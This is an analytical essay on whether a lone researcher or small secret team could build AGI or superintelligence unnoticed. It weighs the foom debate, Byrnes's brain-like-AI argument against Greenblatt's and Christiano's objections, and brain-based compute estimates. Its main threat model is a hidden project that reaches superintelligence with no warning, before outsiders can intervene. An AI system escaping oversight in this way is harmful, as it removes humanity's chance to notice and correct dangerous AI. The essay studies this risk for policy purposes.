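# Could a Lone Researcher or Small Secret Team Build AGI Unnoticed, and Can Policy Act on the Possibility?

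## What is being claimed, and its separate parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people do. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, are trying to build it with very large amounts of computing power. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some writers on AI risk think a much smaller effort could build AGI. In their scenario, a lone researcher or small team works out an unpublished theory of intelligence, turns it into a program and runs it on hardware a private person can afford, without anyone else having any warning. Other researchers call this close to impossible, because progress in AI has so far depended on big computers and a large community of researchers building on one another's results.

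The idea that a lone researcher or small secret team could build AGI unnoticed combines several claims that differ widely in plausibility. It is hard to judge because people tend to accept or reject all of them together. Someone can believe that a far cheaper way to build AGI exists and still doubt that a small secret team will be the one to find it.

### Some vocabulary

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set the parameters in a training run, in which a computer processes data, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. Researchers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and measure hardware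 speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A thousand such chips running for a hundred days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest training runs today use more than that.

A paradigm is a basic approach to building AI. The present one is the large language model, which learns mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. Developers then train it further to reason and follow instructions. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article about an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, reports that he sees limits in such models' ability to learn continuously, model the world, make decisions and form really new concepts. Researchers disagree about whether better versions of existing designs can remove those limits or whether that will take a new paradigm, in which systems learn in a fundamentally different way.

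Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Genewein estimates that it cut the compute needed for training by a factor of three to six each year over the past decade. Better chips also increase the computing available per dollar by a factor of about 1.5 each year.

### Where the idea came from

Byrnes recalls in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a decade or two ago, people who worried about AI commonly discussed a scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. (A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at essentially all intellectual work.) The system would get there through recursive self-improvement, rewriting its own design to produce a better version, which would do the same again, and so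 on. The scenario's best-known advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its early years, the institute pictured a small team building the first AGI.

Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in a live debate in June 2011. The institute turned the exchange into a book in 2013, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's summary of his position, which was that he expected a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours. Hanson accepted that AI would help to improve AI, but he expected the process to be slower and much more spread out. In 2011 he asked whether a small nucleus would end up controlling all the resources or whether the whole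 civilisation would take part. *Tracing the steps* sets that question beside "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase from the same year that became attached to Yudkowsky's scenario.

The claim that a lone researcher or small secret team could build AGI is separate from the claim that AI could advance in a fast, local jump, though the two are easily confused. Such a jump could start inside a company with a hundred thousand chips. A small secret team could also succeed slowly, over ten years of work, with a sudden jump only at the end or not at all. The lone-researcher claim is about who the builder is and what the builder needs, so arguments for a sudden jump don't establish it.

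A participant in a 2012 forum discussion made a different argument, which does not involve runaway self-improvement. He reasoned that general knowledge about AI accumulates, so it becomes increasingly possible for a small group or a single person to put the last pieces together. He granted that a large team can apply more computing power to its own solution, but with diminishing returns. He also argued that a developer who needs no outside money and hopes to get rich has little to gain by announcing the plan, so the first success might come in relative secrecy. Another participant asked why anyone should think that knowledge accumulates fast enough to matter. The answer was that invention in general works by steady small steps, which is true but does not establish how fast knowledge accumulates. Accumulating knowledge also does not favour small developers in particular, since large ones read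 the same papers.

In 2015, Yann LeCun, then director of Facebook's AI research laboratory, told Popular Science for *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* that the film scenario of "some isolated guy in Alaska" with a working AI that nobody else is close to was "completely impossible". He said the problem was too big even for a large company on its own and would take the whole research community. Business Insider's *It's impossible for someone to build a super-intelligent robot in their basement* repeated the remark and added the usual reason, that AI had advanced through the work of thousands of researchers over six decades.

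LeCun was ruling out an inventor who is isolated *and* far ahead of everyone. His remark doesn't cover a small team that reads everybody's papers and gets there six months early. It is also a little at odds with the rest of the interview. His own laboratory had only about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers at the time. He named unsupervised learning, in which machines learn from observation without labelled answers or feedback, as the biggest obstacle, and admitted that the field lacked even "a basic principle on which to build this". One person might supply a missing principle, so this admission supports the case for a lone inventor. Still, LeCun had far more experience than most people of turning a principle into a working machine, and his own early network designs became important through decades of work by many others.

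### Who the builder is

"Small" covers at least four kinds of builder, and people often use evidence about one as evidence about another.

A lone researcher has time, savings, and a few graphics cards or some rented computing. They can also use the papers, software, and open-weight models that other people publish. Open-weight models are trained models whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and modify. Commercial AI assistants provide a kind of labour that a lone researcher in 2015 did not have. The lone researcher has no colleagues to share the work or catch mistakes, but can keep the project secret with almost no effort.

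The builder in the 2012 discussion is a small self-funded team, which has a handful more skilled people than a lone researcher, and their pooled money. They can divide the work and argue with each other. They have no investors, so nobody outside expects progress reports, but they still have to pay for their computing themselves.

A well-funded secretive laboratory operates on a much larger scale. Investors may put in hundreds of millions of dollars or more, enough to hire dozens of experienced researchers and rent other companies' data centres for long periods. The laboratory can keep its methods and results secret, but it can't easily hide that it exists, because its investors, its suppliers and the former employers of its staff know about it.

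Another case is a small group inside a large company or a state. It may have no more people than a start-up, but it can draw on the host's machines, data and internal research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is spending about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). A few people with access to even a thousandth of that are not working on modest hardware. Outsiders may also learn of their work late. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI attributed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, to an internal model more capable than anything it had released. The public heard of that model when the company chose to mention it.

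The basement story is about a lone researcher or a self-funded team. A surprise from a secretive laboratory or a group inside a giant company would be just as real, but it would not show that AGI is cheap to build.

### Being first and catching up

The claim that a small team could build AGI might mean that it could be first, before any large developer, or that it could catch up later, when methods and hardware have become cheaper. These two claims need very different evidence, because being first on a small budget requires something that the large developers lack, while catching up mostly requires waiting.

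How long the wait would be depends on whether the trends hold. At the low end of Genewein's range, algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If cheaper hardware adds a factor of 1.5, the cost falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, and a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in a little under five years. Genewein gives a similar illustration, in which an intellectual task that takes present AI $1 billion of computing might take $1,000 worth in ten years. A trend that has lasted a decade may not last another, but if this one does, catching up will stop being far-fetched fairly soon.

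By the time a team catches up, AGI is public knowledge and the large developers have moved on, so the team's success isn't the surprise that the basement story suggests. The team can still do harm. OpenAI restricts the most dangerous capabilities of its current flagship model to a small group of vetted users, and a private team that built an equivalent model would face no such restriction.

### Whether someone has already built it

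That flagship, GPT-6 Astra, complicates the question of who could be first. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the model's press briefing on 3 September 2026 with the words *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, which Franzen (2026) used as a title. But *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch materials contain no formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

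OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The evidence that Astra meets this definition is mixed. Business Standard reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate workflows with many steps. That is well short of reliable, but a benchmark score alone isn't enough to tell how the model compares with a human worker.

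ARC Prize, which runs tests meant to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes testing Astra in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

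Other people define AGI differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were clumsy but general. Joscha Bach, a veteran of the field, told him that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet, and should be more compact than a person and have read far less.

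The claims got bigger in the autumn, and there was no agreement about them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, produced with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks and the main ones had all succeeded, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not yet recognised it as solved. Elon Musk declared on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and offered no evidence in the post. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that AI still can't drive a car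 in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours of practice.

Google DeepMind's leaders still speak of AGI as a future development. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and has named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the capabilities still missing. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, told the Financial Times at the end of November that AGI remained its guiding ambition, but acknowledged that the term has no universally accepted definition.

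Whether a small secret team could still be first depends on how AGI is defined. If Astra counts as AGI, a frontier developer with enormous resources has already built it, and a small team could only catch up or be first to something more advanced, such as superintelligence. If AGI has the stricter meaning of learning as efficiently as a human across everything a human can learn, probably no one has built it yet. A new theory might supply the missing efficiency, and Bach's compact machine, trained on little text, is close to what believers in a basement AGI have in mind.

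### The four conditions

For a lone researcher or a small self-funded team to build the first AGI unnoticed, all of the following have to be true.

1. *A much cheaper approach exists and is within reach.* It has to cut the cost of AGI to something a private budget can cover, and people have to be able to find it with the knowledge of the next several years. Byrnes is among those who think such an approach exists. A method that nobody could discover before 2080 would not help.
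2. *A small team finds it before the large developers do.* The large developers employ many more researchers, run far more experiments and increasingly use their own models to do research. The small team needs some advantage over all that, or luck.
3. *Little compute and little work separate the idea from a working system.* A final training run may be cheap and still come after thousands of failed experiments, or after years of engineering by hundreds of people. In that case the idea is small and the project isn't.
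4. *Nobody notices in time.* "In time" means while somebody outside the team could still do something about it. Discovery a week after the system has started to act on the world doesn't count.

Which conditions are necessary depends on who is building. A group inside a large company does not need the first condition and needs only a much weaker form of the third, because it has the machines and engineers, though colleagues may notice the work. A team that is only catching up does not need the second condition, and ordinary algorithmic progress may satisfy the first.

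The conditions also affect one another. A very cheap approach would make the third and fourth easier to meet, because a small project has less to build and leaves fewer traces. But it would make the second harder to meet, because it would also be cheap for everyone else to try, including a frontier developer that could run a thousand variants over a weekend.

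## The argument that a few researchers could do it, and the replies

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, defends the basement scenario in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), and he stood by it in a note added in July 2026. He expects a small group with few resources to build superintelligence using a new paradigm, with essentially no warning. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance instead picture language models improving fairly smoothly until they become superintelligent.

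He doesn't expect to convert those people, only to show that his story is coherent, and it mostly is. But it depends heavily on one step, about when a new kind of system would start to impress anyone, and the best replies challenge that step.

### The premises

The argument starts from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm, made of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. It starts out random and learns from experience. Even if this account of the cortex is wrong, the abilities of the brain as a whole still need explaining. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees split. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets, all with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", an algorithm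 compact enough for people to discover. Nobody has discovered it yet; neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models.

Nobody disputes that brains work, but people disagree about how simple the core is and how much simplicity helps. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in a long critical comment under the essay that the brain seems to him far more complex than a language model, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch. He added that a simple core can still take a long time to reach. A 30-page guide could convey much of what makes a modern language model work, yet researchers needed many years to get there.

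The next premise is that language models lack this core. Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI, which should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People can do such things because they work out whatever they need as they go. For example, a person can learn to control an unfamiliar remote-operated robot within hours, without anyone running a research project first. Byrnes thinks developers make up for what language models lack with enormous amounts of compute and engineering, but that no amount of either will turn these models into superintelligence. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, saying only that everyone will find out quite soon.

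Another commenter suspected that language models already have much of the secret. Nerve cells can't adjust their connections by the exact procedure that neural networks use, so the cortex might run a familiar algorithm in a form that nobody recognises. The same commenter pointed out that several rival designs now match the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without clearly beating it. This could mean that scale matters more than design but, as someone replied, it could equally mean that all these designs share a limitation of the whole approach.

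Once somebody has found the core, Byrnes expects the rest to go quickly. He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research and development separate the first version that looks relevant to AGI from superintelligence. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models automate AI research, puts millions of person-years into the same gap. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for the calendar time between a method that looks irrelevant and a superintelligence. His lower limit is zero, since a single training run might go from one to the other within a week. He also thinks that one gaming processor would be enough for the training, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

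Byrnes's argument does not require an AI that rewrites itself. He borrows a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. People who expect language models to improve rapidly usually assume that the difficulty is high and rising but that automated researchers will supply even more effort. Byrnes argues instead that if the difficulty is low once the right method is known, ordinary human effort is enough for a fast rise. Self-improvement could come later and speed up the rise further.

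The last premise is that hardly anybody uses the method until it is nearly finished. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty, which has enthusiasts and a few niche uses but gets little attention from anyone else. A new paradigm might find some profitable work in robotics and still get as little attention. If training is cheap, its developers don't need early revenue to pay for bigger computers, and their engineers would do better to improve the method than to prepare the current version for customers. Byrnes therefore thinks superintelligence may well arrive while its developers are still testing.

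The researchers who worry Byrnes most experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code rather than working in secret. The danger goes unnoticed because few people take the work seriously, though anyone can read it, including the frontier developers. A private team might add the last piece without telling anyone, but in his account most of the research leading to it is public.

### Why the hard work would come first

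Everything about the lack of warning depends on a difference between learning by imitation and learning without it.

A language model learns mainly by predicting human text, so it learns to write what people often write in a given context. This gives results early. Even a mediocre model produces readable sentences and repeats known facts, and each improvement gives its developer something more to show or sell. According to Byrnes, the same mechanism also limits the model. It can absorb what people already know, but it is unclear how imitation would take it much further.

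He compares the other kind of system to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It began with random moves and had no human games to copy, so it had to work out whatever skilled players know to reach their level. Nothing in this method made it stop there, and the same process carried it past the best players without any new idea.

Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would develop in this way. People learn from one another, but not the way a language model does. If Bob tells Alice something she doesn't understand, she notices and asks what he means instead of simply repeating it in similar situations. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can even create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would have no grammar to imitate.

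Before a system of this sort looks relevant, it has to use language and do useful intellectual work that existing models can't. Language models have made that harder, because a new method attracts little attention if ChatGPT already does the same things better. Byrnes says that every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would also stop a system from getting this far. After that, the developers can make the system bigger, speed it up, copy it and let the copies share what they learn. They can also draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details a correct general theory would suddenly make usable.

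Byrnes challenges anyone who expects slow progress from there to name an obstacle that would explain it. The obstacle must let the system do impressive things that are clearly on the way to AGI, yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one that does both.

A commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, because evolution works by local search: it keeps small changes that help and can't plan ahead. If there are twenty such innovations, which would easily fit in the genome, and each is hard to find, researchers might find a few and build an AGI that costs a fortune to run or is only as capable as an unskilled person. They could then need years to find the others. The commenter could see why the first impressive system might take a lot of work, but saw no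 reason why little work should remain after it.

Other participants defended Byrnes on the evolutionary point. They argued that although engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. They also suggested that rat brains may already use all the fundamental insights. Going from rat brains to human brains took many genetic changes to things like blood supply, whereas a programmer can change one number and buy more processors.

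Byrnes answered that weaker versions can exist without contradicting his claim. He counts the 0 to 30 person-years only from when the system does something impressive that other methods can't, and he thinks that happens when the work is almost done.

This defends the claim partly by choosing where to start counting. Each time language models improve, a new method has to do more before it counts as impressive, so the distance left to superintelligence shrinks for reasons unrelated to the brain. Thirty person-years is also an estimate of how much warning other people get, not of the size of the whole project. Byrnes says that making a method relevant in the first place takes a lot of work, so a small team could succeed only if it did that work itself or found most of it in other people's papers.

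### Would someone have found it already?

AI has had huge funding and many clever people for years, so one might expect somebody to have found a far better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

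These examples differ in how much they prove. Suitcase wheels and baseball bats show that people can overlook an easy improvement for decades, but no large research field was looking for either. Bitcoin is closer to the basement story, since it came from one or a few inventors who never gave a real name, but it consisted of a protocol and some code that did not have to learn anything. Byrnes himself raises the obvious objection that chain reactions depended on advances in nuclear physics, and he replies that AI may also depend on some understanding we don't yet have. That is possible, but then the comparison is less an example of something people could have done years earlier.

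Byrnes's better examples come from theory. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved despite a $1 million prize. He imagines a critic saying that it would surely have been proved if companies had spent billions on it, and replies that maybe it would, but not necessarily. He adds that an elegant proof can still be hard to find.

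The imagined critic's view has since gained some support. The proof that Anthropic announced, though not yet officially recognised, came from a language model built by a company that spends billions. Experts can still fail for a very long time to solve a problem that doesn't require billions. But if the example is a guide to who finds hidden solutions, it now favours the frontier developers.

One objection is that language models will reach superintelligence before any other method is ready. Byrnes replies that they won't reach it at all, which is his second premise. Another objection is that language models will discover the new paradigm. Byrnes expects them to remain a helpful research tool, like a search engine or a programming library. If they do discover it, he isn't sure he cares, because his subject is the world after the discovery.

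This second reply doesn't work for judging the basement scenario, because whether a person or a language model has the idea strongly affects who has it first. If the search needs thousands of copies of the best available model, whoever owns the model and the computers to run it has an advantage. A lone researcher with a subscription also gets some of that help, but less of it and later.

### Weaker versions on bigger computers

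Greenblatt thinks the objection that someone would already have found the method is a weak version of a better one, which is that somebody will have an incomplete, inefficient method before anybody has the complete one. The incomplete method will probably work first on a very large computer, because compute can make up for missing ideas. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

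This also lets Greenblatt answer the challenge about what could slow progress down. An early system might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at certain tasks. Researchers would then have to close that gap, and he doesn't think the neuroscience literature would let them do it all at once. Meanwhile, they might run short of compute. They could speed things up by using data centres built for language models, but making more chips takes time. Greenblatt grants that everything could suddenly come together as Byrnes describes, but he thinks it unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research.

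If he is right, a small team is at a disadvantage from the start, because people with a large cluster can get results from an early version of the method that doesn't yet work on small machines. But this assumes that those people have heard of the method and think it worth a large run. A team that kept its insight secret and improved the method on toy problems until it was efficient could skip the stage that needs a large cluster. Whether the team could learn enough from toy problems is a separate, harder question.

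Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with language models. Brains may do little imitation, but an engineer could train a brain-like system on a lot of good human data and get useful results sooner, while the system is still less capable. Progress would then look more gradual, and more people would see it coming.

Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. He thinks that if a module in Alice's brain made her say whatever she had heard Bob say in a similar context, it would get in the way of her understanding. Predicting what Bob would say is useful to her, but it is a different skill from automatically repeating it. As long as a system includes imitation, he expects it to be no better than a language model, and his claims are only about systems that go beyond that.

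Greenblatt replied that this misdescribes language models. He said that training on miscellaneous computer code makes them better in many other contexts, so they don't just repeat things in the contexts where they learned them. In his view, it matters whether developers can get some benefit from human data, not whether the process is called imitation or prediction, or whether the brain's own algorithm uses such data directly. Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument here. Byrnes's argument works only if every way of combining the two approaches fails, or at least adds nothing beyond what language models already do, and a thought experiment about Alice can't show that.

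### What the Go record shows

Because the argument relies on AlphaZero, Greenblatt checked how quickly such programs went from good to superhuman. He used AlphaGo Zero, a closely related DeepMind program that also learned Go from self-play. He measured skill in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely people's abilities spread around the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, someone 2 SD above the median is better than about 98% of people.

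Greenblatt puts a skilled human Go player 2 standard deviations (SD) above the median player, and strongly superhuman play at 7.5 SD, which is 3 SD beyond the best human. A program must therefore improve by 5.5 SD to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play. He estimates that ten times more compute improves a program of this kind by 2 to 4 SD. If each tenfold increase adds r SD, the full improvement takes 10^(5.5/r) times more compute. Greenblatt gives the result as about 30 to 300 times. Gains of 4 SD and 2 SD would give about 24 and 560 times respectively, so he seems to have rounded towards the middle.

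The estimate of r comes mostly from one training curve. Between hours 15 and 40 of a run, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose from 2400, around the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best human. This is a gain of perhaps 1.9 SD for slightly less than three times the compute, which works out to around 4 SD per tenfold increase. Greenblatt warns that such a curve can make progress look faster than it would be across separate runs, each using the best model size for its amount of compute. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger model and apparently needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. He also guesses that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, crossed the human range considerably more slowly.

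Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, expects slower gains for AI in general than in Go. He settles on about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. He bases this partly on the exam results of successive OpenAI models, and he calls the error bars "huge". At 1.2 SD, a climb of 5.5 SD would take nearly 40,000 times more effective compute. But he also looks at how brain size goes with IQ in people, which suggests perhaps 2 to 6 SD per tenfold increase. At 6 SD, the same climb would take only about eight times more. This second estimate favours Byrnes, and it is arguably more relevant to brain-like AI because it is based on brains.

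The calculation's answers run from eight to 40,000, so it can't refute anyone. It does show that a step requiring little extra research may still require much more compute. Byrnes says that getting from human level to well beyond it takes a trivial amount of further research and *more training time*. He supposes that training a system from scratch to adult human level would take a couple of weeks, probably on something like ten data-centre chips. If the Go figures carried over, thirty times as much training would take the same chips more than a year, and three hundred times as much would take over eleven years. A frontier developer with a copy of the program could do either in about an afternoon. The small team might therefore find the method first, but a frontier developer might take it further.

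The longer history of computer Go also fits poorly with the basement story. Greenblatt notes that programs spent many years within the human range, and that rules of thumb and imitation of human games took them quite far. Byrnes accepts the comparison, but likens the older Go programs to language models, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new paradigm. Greenblatt replies that this implies language models would automate a substantial part of human work first, and then a new method would overtake the best humans over a year or two on vast computers. In that case, people would have had warning that powerful AI was coming, though they might still be surprised by who built the last step.

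### Christiano and gradual progress

The belief that a slightly worse version of AGI will come first is older than language models. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the wider economy or a large firm, and he expected the acceleration. He argued that something slightly worse than AGI is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. His proposed test was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

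Christiano was less certain of this view than people tend to assume. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano still gave fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in a long online exchange. Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions come first, but argued that they can be useless. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, he pointed out, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers had prototypes too, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Byrnes later applied the same idea to brain-like AI. It answers Christiano only if intelligence, like flight, has a threshold below which nothing is useful. Language models are evidence that it doesn't always have one, since people have paid for AI at many levels of competence.

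Christiano has also criticised Yudkowsky's old expectation that AGI would come from a small group instead of a large industry. According to Byrnes, Christiano cites it as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement, and elsewhere uses the words "improbable and crazy". A reader of the essay pointed out that Christiano had not called it a *failed* prediction. He objects that it shows a poor grasp of how scientific fields work. That objection can be right or wrong today, but whether the prediction has failed depends on who builds AGI, and therefore on whether one thinks somebody already has.

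The weakness in Christiano's reasoning, as applied to small teams, is that it concerns the order of events more than who is responsible for them. One group could build the poor version and then the good version eighteen months later, without anyone else taking an interest in the first. This is harder if the poor version is valuable, because its builders have strong reasons to sell it and rivals have strong reasons to copy it, so the field is crowded by the time the good version arrives. If the poor version has no value, the group can carry on undisturbed. The economic argument therefore also depends on whether partial versions are useful.

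### A new paradigm without a basement

Someone can agree with Byrnes that AGI needs a new paradigm and still expect a large company to build it. Alexander (2026) wrote *New Paradigms Won't Save You* mainly for people who think AGI is comfortably far off because it needs a new paradigm.

Alexander estimates the wait for the next major advance with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. More exactly, the chance that the wait lasts at least another s years is t/(t + s). The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so the chance of an equally important advance is one quarter within three years and one half within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches one quarter after about five years. He thinks the real wait will be shorter because the number of researchers has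 grown so fast and AI will increasingly help them.

The calculation is weak evidence, because its only information about AI is two dates and an advance as important as the transformer might not lead to AGI. Still, Byrnes reaches a similar estimate by different reasoning, giving "probably 5 to 25 years" for the next paradigm. A commenter on his essay doubted that AGI would come within a decade if language models stalled, and put the chance at about 20%. None of them thinks the first condition, that a better approach is within reach, is far-fetched, but only Byrnes expects that approach to be so cheap.

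Alexander disagrees with him about what happens next. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. A company willing to bet on a new method in 2030 could quickly train a model the size of a human brain. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the frontier developers try proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from where it stopped.

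Alexander's account leaves an opening for outsiders, though he doesn't dwell on it. He believes frontier developers won't risk pursuing new paradigms as long as scaling still works. If so, anybody with a very different idea has less competition now than they will have later. The few months of confusion also depend on a good method showing its quality when somebody tries it. Byrnes thinks the right method would look unremarkable until it was almost complete, so a company could test an early version, see little promise and drop it.

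### Where the two sides part

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Both can imagine a learning method much better than today's, and both think it could change the world within a few years of its discovery. They disagree about whether an incomplete version would be useful, whether developers could combine it with human data or language models, and whether it would work first on a large cluster. Byrnes's argument holds only if all three answers are no, or nearly no. A yes to any of them would give other people some warning, and a yes to the last would also put the frontier developers ahead.

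The argument also assumes that language models will stall short of AGI, and the models of 2026 provide some evidence against this. GPT-6 Astra did well in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, where it had to work things out on the spot, which Byrnes says language models can't do well enough. He also put the natural ceiling of imitation at existing human knowledge, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it stands, was not in any training text.

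He has a reasonable defence. A computer can check results in mathematics and in games with fixed rules, which lets developers train a model on its own successes. Founding a company gives no such quick and certain feedback, and no model has met his billion-dollar test. Astra isn't yet reliable at automating ordinary workflows, let alone running a business, and Demis Hassabis still counts continuous learning among the missing capabilities. In his July 2026 note, Byrnes also makes an argument that would hold whatever language models do next. He argues that their long series of small improvements reflects their dependence on data and compute, so it is a poor guide to how a brain-like method would develop.

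So language models may still stall, but they would now do so at a higher level, which changes the scenario even if Byrnes is right about everything else. They are now much harder to class with search engines and programming libraries. A new paradigm would appear in a world where machines already do original research, and people would be using those machines to look for it too. Frontier developers can use the most capable models internally before anyone else has access, as OpenAI did with its internal model on the Navier–Stokes problem.

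## How much computing the scenario needs

Byrnes expects one gaming processor to be enough to train human-level AGI from scratch. Almost anyone could afford that, but if his estimate is a million times too low, only governments and the richest companies could afford the hardware. Nobody can measure how much compute an undiscovered method would need, so researchers estimate it from the human brain and from language models. The brain has general intelligence, but it is unclear how to count its operations. Language models' operations are much easier to count, but these models may not be AGI.

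### What a brain does in a lifetime

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do any task a brain can do. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. His main approach is based on counting the signals that nerve cells pass to one another at junctions called synapses. A companion report by Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, quotes his figures as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each active about 0.1 to 2 times per second. If one arithmetic operation were enough to imitate each signal, a computer would need 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and it would need more if the signals have to be imitated in greater detail. Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

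Among other checks on this range, Carlsmith took the computing that machines use to do the visual cortex's job fairly well and scaled it up to the whole brain. He treats the result as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low. Physics also suggests an upper limit, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain's energy supply is limited. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task takes more than 10²¹. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

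These are rates for running a finished system, and training one usually takes far more computation. One image classifier Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. But a brain learns while it runs, so multiplying its rate by the time it takes to grow up gives a rough training figure. Cotra uses 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith's whole range gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

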